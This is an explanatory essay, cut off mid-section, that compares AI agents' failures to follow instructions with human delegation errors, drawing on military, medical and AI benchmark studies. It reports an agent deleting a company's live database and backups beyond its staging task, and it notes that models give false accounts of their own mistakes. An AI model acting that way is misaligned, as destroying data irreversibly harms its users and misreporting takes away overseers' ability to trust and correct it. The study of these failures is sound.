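# Are AI agents' instruction failures different in kind from human delegation errors?

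## What counts as an instruction failure, and what "different in kind" could mean

An instruction failure occurs when one party gives another a task and the result is not what the first party meant. Managers see such failures with assistants, contractors and new employees, and people who delegate to AI agents now see failures that look much the same. An agent may delete the wrong file, send the right file to the wrong person, or finish the job in a way nobody wanted. Some people think these are ordinary delegation errors by a new sort of worker, some think they are different in kind, and others think the two are only partly alike. Much of the disagreement depends on what "kind" means.

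The delegator is the person who hands over a task, and the worker is whoever carries it out, human or AI agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation as more than dividing up work. Their definition includes the transfer of authority and responsibility, clear boundaries and clarity of intent, and they apply it to both human and AI workers. Every handover leaves something unspecified. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that nobody can specify every contingency in advance, so the outcome depends on who may decide when an unforeseen case comes up.

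A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says that the model first learns patterns from large amounts of data, in pre-training, and that developers later refine its capabilities and behaviour, in post-training. Post-training shapes how the model responds to people.

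An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, adapts to uncertain outcomes and works with little or no human oversight. In the coding agents that Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the model proposes a command or a file edit, the surrounding software (the "harness") runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends. The model receives the request and these results through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A fact that never enters the window can affect what the agent does only if the model learned it in training.

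### "Clear out the old client files before Friday"

Suppose the manager of a small accountancy firm writes that one sentence, and that it goes to three workers in three otherwise identical offices: an assistant in the first week of the job, a contractor who reorganises records for many firms, and an AI agent with access to the shared drive and the office email. The manager has left several things unsaid:

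- Which files are old. They could be the files of clients who have left, files that nobody has opened for years, or earlier drafts of documents still in use.
- Whether to delete the files or archive them.
- Who may decide the doubtful cases, and whether anything needs the manager's consent first.
- Why Friday.

The reason for the deadline may be the most useful of these, though it looks the least important. If auditors arrive on Friday, deleting the files could be the worst thing the worker can do. If a storage contract runs out on Friday, moving the files to another disk would be enough. If builders are coming to clear the corridor, the manager meant paper files.

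Pu and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, examined how agents failed on 33 test tasks and sorted such gaps into four types of missing information: goal, constraint, input and context. Whether to delete or archive is a question about the goal, the manager's consent is a constraint, the choice of files is an input, and the reason for Friday is context. When information about the expected output was missing, their agents tended to produce work that was correct on some reading but not what the user needed.

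How much the gaps matter depends on what context the worker has. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, call a request underspecified when its wording and the available context still fit more than one intended course of action. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. The manager's sentence is ambiguous whoever reads it, but it may be specific enough for a colleague who did the same clear-out under the same manager last year.

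That colleague has common ground, which the three workers mostly lack. The philosopher Paul Grice brought the term into the study of language use in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. The psychologist Herbert Clark built a theory of conversation on it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. The manager and the assistant have a mutual belief that a file is old after seven years only if each believes it and assumes the other does too. Otherwise the manager has no good reason to leave the number out, and the assistant has no good reason to rely on it.

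The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes personal common ground, which people build through shared experience, from communal common ground, which comes with membership of a profession or culture. The assistant has a few days' worth of personal common ground with the manager. The contractor has almost none, but has a good deal of communal common ground, since people in the records trade share ideas about how long firms keep different records. The entry calls chatbots "nonstandard" partners because they have no biography from which to build personal common ground, and because the only community that English-speaking chatbots share with people is that of English speakers. The second claim understates what current models can draw on, since a model can also explain the retention rules for tax records. Still, the manager can guess what a records contractor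 takes for granted, but has much less to go on with the agent.

The agent may also have an advantage over the assistant, because it can search years of the manager's email, which may include a message that settles what "old" means. But the manager does not know whether the agent has opened that message, and it remains context rather than common ground until both the manager and the agent can count on it.

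People add to their common ground as they talk, a process that Clark and Brennan call grounding, and they aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes". A worker can help by asking a clarifying question to settle what the delegator meant. A worker who does not ask falls back on a default, which is whatever that worker assumes when the request leaves something open. Clark and Brennan's theory also gives the manager some excuse for being brief, because speakers try to keep down the combined effort of both sides, and saying something rough and letting the listener query it often takes less effort than composing a perfect sentence. That works only if the listener does query it. Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways this fails among people. An experienced person overestimates what a junior worker knows and so underspecifies the request, and the junior worker keeps quiet because the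 other person is much more senior.

The more damage a mistake could do, the more understanding a worker needs. A worker who archives the wrong folder can put it back. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

### Three failures with one outcome

On Friday evening, the folder for Harlow is gone. Harlow has not been in touch for two years but is still a client. This could have happened in at least three ways.

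The failure may have been a misreading, in which the worker took "old" to mean untouched for two years and the manager meant something else. If the manager had added "keep everything for Harlow" and the worker deleted the folder anyway, it was an instruction violation, a failure to follow a clearly stated instruction. (Safety researchers often reserve "violation" for a deliberate breach, but here the term covers both deliberate and unintended ones.) The worker may also have understood the request but been unable to carry it out, for example because a search for closed accounts also returned some open ones and the worker could not tell them apart.

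The finished action rarely shows which of these happened. In an example from She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent calls the tool that sends Daniel money. The request was clear, so the agent did not misread a vague instruction, but the tool call alone does not show whether it lost track of the instruction or could not use the tools correctly. In another of their examples, the user tells the agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays overdue tickets. This is a misreading, because the instruction had several possible meanings and the agent acted on one without asking.

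Real incidents are even harder to classify. Ji and colleagues describe the PocketOS case of 2026, in which an agent working on a task in a staging environment (a copy of a system for testing changes) reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. They attribute the deletion to underspecification, because the instruction did not enforce the intended scope. Someone who saw only the empty database could just as easily suspect that the agent had broken a clear limit or was incompetent.

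Experiments can do better by holding the task fixed and changing only the words. Ji and colleagues built 69 families of software-operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches of code, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The tools, the environment and the correct action stayed the same. Among other things, they varied how precisely the instruction identified its target, from a full and unique name to phrases such as "the old one" that, like "the old client files", matched several candidates. In runs where the agent acted at all, it took the correct action and no other 67.9% of the time when the instruction named the target, and 8.6% of the time when the reference was vaguest. Wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Since the work itself was no harder, lack of ability cannot explain the drop.

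These rates exclude runs in which the agent did nothing. The cases with fully named targets include some instructions that were vague in other ways, so not all of the remaining failures there are failures of skill. The models were also small or older, so only the design carries over to newer agents.

Separating violations from misreadings requires a different kind of scoring. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote fully specified versions of 48 tasks, then made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or left them out. They scored task completion separately from compliance with the intended constraints. Compared with the fully specified versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. An agent given unclear constraints typically finishes the job but breaks a rule along the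 way, as when it tidies the drive by Friday and Harlow's folder is lost in the process.

Huang and colleagues held the agents to the same constraints in every version of the request, including those that did not disclose them. An agent that breaks a rule nobody told it has not violated an instruction, so the fall in compliance should not be read as disobedience. A test of instruction violations has to look at requests that stated the rule clearly.

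### Same error, same cause, same remedy

Two failures can be of the same kind in at least three senses. They can look the same from outside, have the same cause, or respond to the same remedy. The client files show how easily two failures can be the same in one sense and different in another.

Suppose the assistant and the AI agent both delete Harlow's folder. The assistant's last employer treated any client as closed after two years of silence, and the assistant kept following that rule. The agent sorted the folders by date and removed the oldest, perhaps because the model's training text usually pairs instructions to clear out old files with deletion by age. The visible error is the same, but the causes differ. Yet if the office required the manager to approve a list before anyone deleted anything, a manager who read the list would catch the mistake in both cases.

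Failures with the same cause can need different remedies. Suppose neither the human assistant nor the AI agent could have known that Harlow was still a client. The assistant will probably pick up such facts over lunch within a month, but the agent will not, so somebody has to write them down where it will read them.

Two rival explanations of instruction failures recur in arguments about AI agents. According to the pattern explanation, a model fails because it reproduces patterns in its training text instead of understanding the request. According to the missing-context explanation, a worker, whether a person or a model, fails because it never received the information needed to work out what was intended. The two can both apply to the same failure, because a worker who lacks a relevant fact has to fall back on a default, and a model's default most likely comes from its training.

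Arguments often shift from one sense to another. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders mostly avoid this in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). They argue that language models' errors look unlike human ones because they do not cluster around difficult topics and come without the "I don't know" that people offer near the edge of their knowledge. Their claim, made in January 2025 about the models of the time, concerns visible errors, chiefly mistakes of fact and reasoning. They are more moderate about remedies. Some human safeguards, such as making the worker double-check, carry over in part, while other safeguards suit only machines, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words, which no person would put up with.

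Medical safety practice has long separated the remedy for an error from its cause. Hospital staff count the instruments after an operation, and the count catches a missing clamp whether the surgeon was tired, distracted or badly trained. James Reason, who studied human error, called this the system approach. *It is time to talk about people* explains that the approach assumes people will make mistakes and relies on several barriers, each with its own weaknesses, so that harm follows only when the weaknesses line up. An approval list is one such barrier. Its weakness is that a manager can sign off four hundred folder names in ten seconds, which protects nobody's files, whoever drew up the list. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, that users approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been harmless, but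 Anthropic itself connected the figure with approval fatigue.

Each sense needs its own evidence. To show that the errors look the same, researchers would have to give people and AI agents the same requests and files, then have judges compare the types and number of errors without knowing who made them. Such comparisons are scarce. Ji and colleagues compare agents with other agents, as do Huang and colleagues. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) do compare conversations between people with conversations between people and models, but they caution that differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult.

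Finding the cause of an error requires changing one suspected cause at a time. Suppose someone adds a note to the folder saying that Harlow is still a client. If both the assistant and the agent then keep the folder, missing context caused both errors. If the assistant keeps it but the agent deletes it even with the note in its context window, the agent's error had some further cause. That result would fit the pattern explanation but wouldn't prove it. Showing that a model's behaviour changes with the phrasing of a request wouldn't be enough either, since, as Schneier and Sanders point out, people's answers to opinion polls also change with phrasing. The agent's own explanation of why it deleted the folder is weak evidence, because models can give plausible but false accounts of their mistakes.

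A claim about remedies can be tested without a theory of cause, by having human and AI workers do the job with and without the safeguard. The trial should measure wrong deletions, the manager's time, and how many old files are still on the drive on Friday. If it measured only wrong deletions, a worker who deleted nothing would get a perfect score.

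## The case that they are the same kind: people misread orders, hand-offs and briefs too

The argument that human and AI failures are the same kind starts with the ambiguity of the message. Suppose the accountancy manager sends the same sentence about old client files in two different years, wanting the files deleted one year and archived the other. If the folders and everything else the worker can see are also the same, a worker who has to act without asking can get both years right only by luck. A worker's best possible success rate is the probability of the most likely reading, given everything the worker can see. If seven in ten managers who write that sentence want the files archived, a worker who always archives will be right 70% of the time, and even a more intelligent worker could not do better without more information.

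That ceiling applies to people and language models alike, and it is hard to dispute. But it covers only failures in which the worker could not have found the missing fact anywhere, and it doesn't show how close any worker comes to it. To find out how much the ceiling explains, we have to look at what goes wrong when people delegate to people.

### What senders leave out

Armies have worked harder than most organisations at putting intent into words. Since 1982, US Army doctrine has included the "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired outcome, meant to help subordinates adapt when the plan no longer applies. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) reviews the small body of research on these statements. Two of the researchers, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, compare intent to an iceberg. The explicit order is the part above the water, and the much larger part below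 is the personal, military and cultural expectations that the commander assumes the reader shares.

In the early 1990s the decision researcher Gary Klein and colleagues examined 35 intent statements from US field exercises for seven kinds of content: the mission's higher purpose, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, key decisions, constraints, and "anti-goals", or outcomes to avoid. Stewart reports that 34 of the statements described the desired outcome, but only eight explained the higher purpose. Anti-goals were the rarest. More than a third of the content described the plan itself, which the orders already set out elsewhere. Klein thought purposes might be missing partly because the exercise did not simulate the formations above the brigade.

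These commanders left out much the same things as the accountancy manager, who did not explain why Friday mattered or what must not disappear. Writing more does not necessarily help. One brigade commander at the US National Training Center was proud of a long, carefully written intent statement, most of which told each unit how to do its job. When a subordinate later asked for clarification, the commander gave an irritated answer that was arguably a better statement of intent: if this unit got its part wrong, another task force would not be able to get through.

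### Thirty-two surprises

In a study published in 2000, Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, tested whether such statements work. Four active-duty battalions took part: two armour, one mechanised infantry and a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received an order from the brigade above, with maps, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They believed the exercise was practice in writing orders.

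Shattuck then introduced two surprise situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer complete their own missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate goal. In the other, they had finished their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described how they expected each company commander to respond, and the company commanders separately described what they would do. There were 16 company commanders with two reports each, for a total of 32 episodes.

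The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses (53%) matched their intent. Shattuck doubted six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the available information and arrived at the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 responses (34%) matched.

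The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and longer service did not visibly help. But with only 16 officers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Stewart argues that the scoring may have been too strict. Some armies treat intent as a pointer to a particular solution, while others treat it as a boundary within which subordinates may choose. Shattuck's battalion commanders seem to have judged whether each response matched their own proposed course of action, but a different response could still have been within the intent. Restoring the three loosely judged matches raises the count to 14 of 32, or 44%, and some of the 15 rejected responses might qualify too. A test of an AI agent that accepts only one correct action will likewise count a sensible alternative as an error.

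Shattuck also recorded what the unsuccessful commanders did:

- They generally did not refer to the battalion commander's statement of intent.
- Some had weak tactical knowledge. One decided to move the company when there was no time to do so, and the enemy would have struck its flank on the way.
- A few could not tolerate uncertainty and decided not to act until they knew more.
- Some misjudged the information they had. They received reports on enemy units, for example, but did not work them into their picture of the battle.
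- Some held rigidly to procedure in a situation that was new. When something major happened nearby, they carried on with the assigned mission even though the event put the larger goal at risk.
- In some cases the company commander and the battalion commander disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

Several of these errors could be mistaken for a machine's. An officer who keeps pursuing the assigned mission as the reason for it disappears is doing what people complain about in software.

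However, the list fits poorly with the view that missing information causes these failures. In both situations the intent statement contained enough to help the company commander choose a response. The disagreement over terms was a gap in common ground, and weak tactical knowledge was a gap in the officer's own background, but in most of the other cases the officer had useful information and didn't use it well. So the study gives only limited support to the claim that the message lacked what the reader needed, and better support to the claim that people also fail when the context is in front of them. If an AI agent deletes Harlow's folder despite a note in its context window, that alone does not set it apart from a human worker.

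### Senders' confidence

Delegators can add to a message if they know it is unclear, but studies of doctors and of ordinary speakers suggest that people often don't realize when they have been unclear.

*Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) studied first-year doctors on the children's service at the University of Chicago. After a hand-off between shifts, the researchers asked the departing intern to predict which pieces of information the incoming intern would report as important for each patient, and why. They then asked the incoming intern what was important and why. Across 52 interviews covering 72 patients, the most important item was not communicated 60% of the time, although the departing intern believed that it had been. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items. Both still rated the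 hand-offs highly.

Conditions were better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room, with more experienced doctors supervising. The interns could also consult their written notes during the research interviews, so poor memory is a weak explanation for the miscommunication.

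The 60% figure includes disagreement about what was important as well as loss of information. An incoming intern who heard about a drug reaction but thought something else mattered more would count as a failure. The study also did not measure harm to patients. Still, a busy doctor acts first on what seems most important, so a fact that the doctor heard but ranked low may not help the patient much.

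Chang and colleagues found that departing interns got across 65% of to-do items and 69% of items that told the next doctor what to do if something happened, but only 38% of plain items of knowledge. On these figures, a to-do item like "Ring me before you touch Harlow" would be more likely to survive a hand-off in the accountancy office than an item of knowledge like "Harlow is still a client". The interns' wording may have mattered, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because tasks and background facts differ in other ways too. For example, a task may be easier to recognise as important.

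In a laboratory study, *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (Keysar and Henly, 2002), speakers consistently overestimated how well they were understood. They said ambiguous sentences aloud to convey one particular meaning, then estimated whether the listener had understood it. The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that they overestimated their success even after a warning, because they thought their intonation had made the meaning clear. Knowing the intended meaning, and so hearing it in the words, cannot be the whole cause, because overhearers who had been told the meaning did not systematically overestimate the speakers' success. Keysar suggests that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who choose their own lottery numbers.

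Email has similar problems. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) describes 2005 work by Justin Kruger and colleagues in which people who sent a sarcastic email "heard" the sarcasm as they wrote and assumed it was obvious. The recipients also overestimated how well they had understood. Their overconfidence matters for delegation because a worker who feels sure what an instruction means has no reason to ask about it.

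*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* measured both speakers and listeners. The researchers sat 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers back to back and gave them 12 ambiguous phrases, each with four possible meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question or a hint that the other person had been unfaithful. The speaker tried to convey one of the four meanings by voice alone. A listener guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

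| | Chinese listeners | American listeners who knew no Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings the listeners identified correctly | 44% | 35% |
| Success the speakers expected | 70% | 50% |
| Success the listeners expected | 85% | 65% |

In 61% of attempts by pairs who shared a language, speaker and listener both believed they had succeeded, but they were wrong in about half of those cases. Their confidence was only weakly correlated with their accuracy. The average correlation was 0.17 for listeners and 0.23 for speakers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

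The researchers chose the phrases for their ambiguity, so the results don't show how often ordinary messages fail. The listeners also couldn't reply. The researchers apply their findings directly to one-way messages such as emails and notes, and more tentatively to conversation, where people can notice a misunderstanding and repair it. A typed request to an AI agent that starts work immediately is closer to a one-way message.

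Even a reply can mislead. In an example from the paper, a travel agent asked a customer for a first initial and surname. The customer said "Y", and the agent, hearing "why", explained that it was for the reservation. The customer cleared this up and spelled the surname, B-A-S-S-O-K. The agent said OK and issued a ticket to Y. Bass.

Closeness may make people overestimate understanding more. Earlier research that the paper cites found more overestimation among close friends than among strangers. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their grasp of what a speaker meant by a wider margin in Spanish than in a distant Chinese dialect, while Mandarin speakers overestimated more with the Chinese dialect. In both groups, the closer language made listeners more confident. Familiarity may also have raised the confidence of Shattuck's officers faster than their understanding,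 which could explain why long service did not help them, but he did not measure confidence. An agent's fluent English might similarly make a manager feel better understood than the manager is, though none of these experiments included an AI agent.

Senders' overconfidence about being understood is probably the best evidence from research on people that the failures are the same kind, because the delegator is human whether a person or an agent does the work. A manager who overestimates how much of the sentence about old files an assistant will understand does not judge any better when sending it to an agent.

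### Briefs for strangers

A contractor often works from a written brief with little shared history, and is in that respect closer to an AI agent than a long-serving colleague is. Software contracting has a field called requirements engineering, which deals with finding out and writing down what a system must do. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, analysed survey answers from 228 organisations in ten countries, which they collected in 2014 and 2015. Respondents chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21, and indicated which of them had caused a project to fail. These four came up most often:

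| Problem | Organisations that named it | Of those, blamed it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Poor communication between project team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Moving targets (changing goals, processes or requirements) | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Underspecified requirements that are too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 |

Incomplete or hidden requirements ranked among the top three problems in every group, regardless of the organisation's size or whether it planned everything in advance or worked in short cycles. Respondents also explained how information was lost. In one large company, sales teams and product managers stood in for the software's users. Smaller firms described customers who skipped meetings or who "have no time to explain what they actually need".

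Requirements that change during a project cause a different sort of failure from the others. A team may understand a request perfectly in March and deliver it in September, by which time the customer wants something else. A longer brief would not have helped, because nobody had the missing information when the project began. Both a software firm and an AI agent on a long task have to go back and check whether the requirements have changed.

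The survey records opinions, and a supplier has some motive to blame the customer. Earlier work by members of the same project suggests that both sides share the blame. Austrian and Brazilian respondents most often attributed incomplete requirements to causes that included unclear business needs and the team's own lack of qualifications, experience and knowledge of the customer's field. As with Shattuck's officers, the reader's background mattered as well as the content of the message.

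Paid online "microtasks", such as labelling a picture, are an extreme case of delegation. The client and the worker are strangers, the job may last a minute, and the written instructions are often all that passes between them. Clients have tended to blame bad results on careless workers. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, also examined the instructions. They surveyed 100 workers on the CrowdFlower platform, and had workers separately rate how clear the goal and the steps were in a sample of 7,100 tasks from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers found the tasks moderately clear. *Supporting Requesters in Writing Clear Crowdsourcing Task Descriptions Through Computational Flaw Assessment* attributes unsatisfactory answers particularly to ambiguous and incomplete descriptions, often written by inexperienced clients.

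Workers often attempt these unclear tasks anyway because, as Gadiraju and colleagues explain, they are balancing their need for money against their need for a good reputation on the platform. They earn nothing while they puzzle over a badly written task.

The theory of incomplete contracts gives a more general explanation for the gaps in briefs. Contracts leave out some cases because nobody foresees them, some because writing them down takes time and money, and others because a court could not verify what happened. The parties rely on something outside the contract to settle these cases.

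Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compare an AI system's reward to a contract, because its designers cannot list everything they care about. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward covers only boxes, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase. A human worker whose contract covered only boxes would still walk round it, because law, custom and ordinary expectations supply the missing term.

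The theory partly supports the claim that the failures are the same kind, because people and machines both receive incomplete instructions, and better drafting can shrink the gaps but not remove them. But it also gives a reason to expect differences, because a worker has to draw on something to fill the gaps. The robot in the example has only its reward to guide it. A language model's training text includes a great deal of law and custom, so it may well have learned to avoid the vase, and today's agents probably differ less from people than the robot does.

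### From similar failures to a similar cause

Soldiers, doctors and contractors fail in many of the same situations as AI agents, such as when the purpose is missing, a term has two meanings, the situation changes, or the sender thinks the message was clear. The studies don't show that these failures have the same cause.

Workers go ahead with tasks they do not properly understand for various reasons. An online worker may do so because stopping costs money, a new employee because asking a question feels embarrassing, and the recipient of an email because they wrongly believe they understood it. An AI agent has no income or office reputation to protect. If it also goes ahead, the reason may be its training, the way its software handles questions, or text in its context window that made one interpretation look certain. Someone who saw only the finished work could not tell these causes apart.

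The human failure rates also can't serve as a benchmark for agents. Shattuck's 34%, the interns' 60% and the Mandarin listeners' 44% measure different things, and two of the three come from situations researchers designed to be difficult. The studies show that people misunderstand such instructions too, but because none of them gave the same brief to people and to AI agents, they don't show whether agents do so more often.

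Agents have done better when researchers supplied the missing information, as when Ji and colleagues named the target in full. The human studies include no equally clean test. Shattuck did not give some officers a vaguer order for comparison, so the effect of the intent statement is unknown. Many officers failed even though they had the statement.

The ceiling on success can also mislead if we infer too much from it. Failures that no worker could have avoided with the available information are alike in one important respect, but workers who are wrong equally often may be wrong in different ways. Suppose the assistant and the agent each misjudge three folders in ten. Their error rates are the same, but the assistant archives doubtful folders while the agent deletes them, so only the agent has lost the Harlow file.

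### Whether a shared remedy is enough

A defender of the view can reply that the manager doesn't need to know what causes each failure. If the same change to the brief makes both the human assistant and the AI agent more likely to do what the manager meant, the failures are the same kind for practical purposes. Much of ordinary management relies on this reasoning, as do structured hand-off programmes in hospitals, which give every doctor the same format without first asking why each one leaves things out.

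The studies of human delegation suggest several changes that do not depend on how the worker's mind works. The manager could state the purpose and the outcomes to avoid, which Klein's commanders mostly omitted, and turn background facts into instructions. In Keysar and Henly's study, overhearers who knew what the speaker meant did not systematically overestimate how well it came across, so a colleague who knows what the manager wants may judge the brief better than the manager does. Having a colleague check the brief would work for any reader, though nobody seems to have tried it on briefs for AI agents.

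Shattuck turned his experiment into a training method that managers could borrow. The commander and the subordinates separately work through a few invented surprises, reasoning aloud on video, and then meet to compare the recordings. The accountancy manager could do a small version of this by asking the worker, before any work starts, what it would do with a client who has been silent for two years but has never closed the account. An agent can answer this as readily as a human assistant can. The answer would not guarantee what the agent does later, but a wrong answer would expose the misreading before the agent deletes the folder.

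The reply is weakest where a remedy depends on something that only one kind of worker has. A platform could pay online workers for the time they spend reporting unclear instructions, which would remove their reason to guess, but paying an agent would do nothing. Shattuck also advised commanders to spend time with their subordinates, formally and socially, so that the subordinates would learn how they think. A human assistant remembers what such contact teaches, but an agent may have it only if somebody writes it down.

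A remedy may help both workers but help one much more than the other. Suppose a line about the auditors prevents nine in ten of the assistant's wrong deletions and three in ten of the agent's. The manager has reason to write it for both, but only the agent's work would still need checking folder by folder. To find out why the line helps the agent less, someone would have to look at how the agent uses what it reads.

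## The case that they are different in kind: a language model completes patterns

When an agent deletes Harlow's folder, a colleague may tell the agent's manager that the agent "only matches patterns". The same remark would fit if the agent had kept the folder, since it would then have matched the right pattern instead of the wrong one. To show that models fail differently from people, the pattern explanation has to predict which requests models will get wrong, and these must include some that people handle well.

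Models can do more than repeat what they have seen, contrary to what one version of this claim predicts. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nobody had written that disproof down before, so the model cannot have copied it. But a mathematical conjecture has one exact meaning, so the result doesn't settle how models read requests with ambiguous phrases like "old client files".

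More careful versions of this argument concern which tasks a model does well or badly. Researchers have tested whether accuracy falls when a task or its answer is rare in the training text, whether a sentence's structure can affect the model's response more than its meaning does, and whether behavior learned in post-training overrides clear instructions.

### Why rarity should matter

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply an idea from biology to language models: knowing what an animal had to do to survive helps predict what it will be good at. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. Language models had to predict the next word in internet text, a task called autoregression. The researchers therefore expected models to do worse on tasks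 that are rare in that text, and worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. They expected unlikely inputs to hurt performance too, but less. They expected these effects even when the rare task is no harder than a common one and a fixed rule determines the answer.

The argument about unlikely answers uses Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect looking for the output with the largest value of

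P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the candidate is as text, whatever the input. If a coded message has exactly one correct decoding, a perfect decoder gives every wrong sentence a fit of zero, so it doesn't matter how common the sentence is. A trained model's estimates are rarely that exact. Suppose a model gives the correct sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one a fit of 0.01, but the wrong sentence is a thousand times more common. Multiplying the two terms gives a ratio of 0.9 to 10, so the wrong sentence scores higher. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model literally does this calculation, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.

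Favouring what is common is sensible when a request is ambiguous. The worker who always archives the files, because seven in ten managers want that, does as well as anyone could. But favouring what is common is a mistake when the request is clear. Suppose the accountancy manager writes, "Keep the first draft of each letter and delete the later ones." People usually want the opposite. If the prediction carries over to office work, an agent will get this instruction wrong more often than the usual one, even though both are equally easy to carry out.

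### Shifting by one, two and three

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx". There are 25 possible shifts, but only three are common in internet text. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on forums, a shift of one to explain how the cipher works, and a shift of three because Julius Caesar used it.

McCoy and colleagues asked two 2023 OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. They always told the model the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and at least half with a shift of 13, but fewer than 3% with any other shift, including 2% with a shift of two. Shifting by two is no harder than shifting by three, so difficulty cannot explain the gap between them.

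Some of the wrong answers were fluent. When the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. With the shift held at 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences that the researchers had made improbable by replacing words and shuffling them.

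GPT-4 showed the same gap on other tasks:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Turn a sentence into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | 39% | Use an invented variant that adds "-uv" | 13% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
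| Sort words into alphabetical order | 80% | Sort them into reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending numerical order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), which suggests that it had trouble with reverse alphabetical lists because they are rare, not because sorting backwards is harder.

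Rare inputs had weaker and less consistent effects, except when the task required recalling a stored fact. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. These errors reflect an ordinary lack of knowledge, and an agent with a search tool could look up the date.

Another of their tests helps distinguish the pattern explanation from the missing-context explanation. The researchers asked GPT-4 to replace every letter in a sentence with the one to its right on a keyboard, which is easy for a person looking at a keyboard. GPT-4 got no sentence entirely right, and its typical answer needed 18 single-character corrections. When the prompt included the keyboard layout, that fell to eight. When the prompt listed the replacement for every letter, it fell to four, but GPT-4 still got only 12% of the sentences entirely right. This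 is close to leaving a note in Harlow's folder. Supplying the missing information removed most of the errors, but GPT-4 still made many when the prompt contained everything it needed.

The tests have limited bearing on delegation because the instructions were clear. GPT-4 probably understood that it was supposed to shift letters by two places but could not do it, so most of these failures come from a lack of ability, not from misreading the instructions. For most tests, the researchers also asked for an answer without step-by-step working, though they knew that showing the working could raise scores. They claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models cannot do them, and they left the effects of post-training for later work.

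### The same tests on a reasoning model

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to work through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*.

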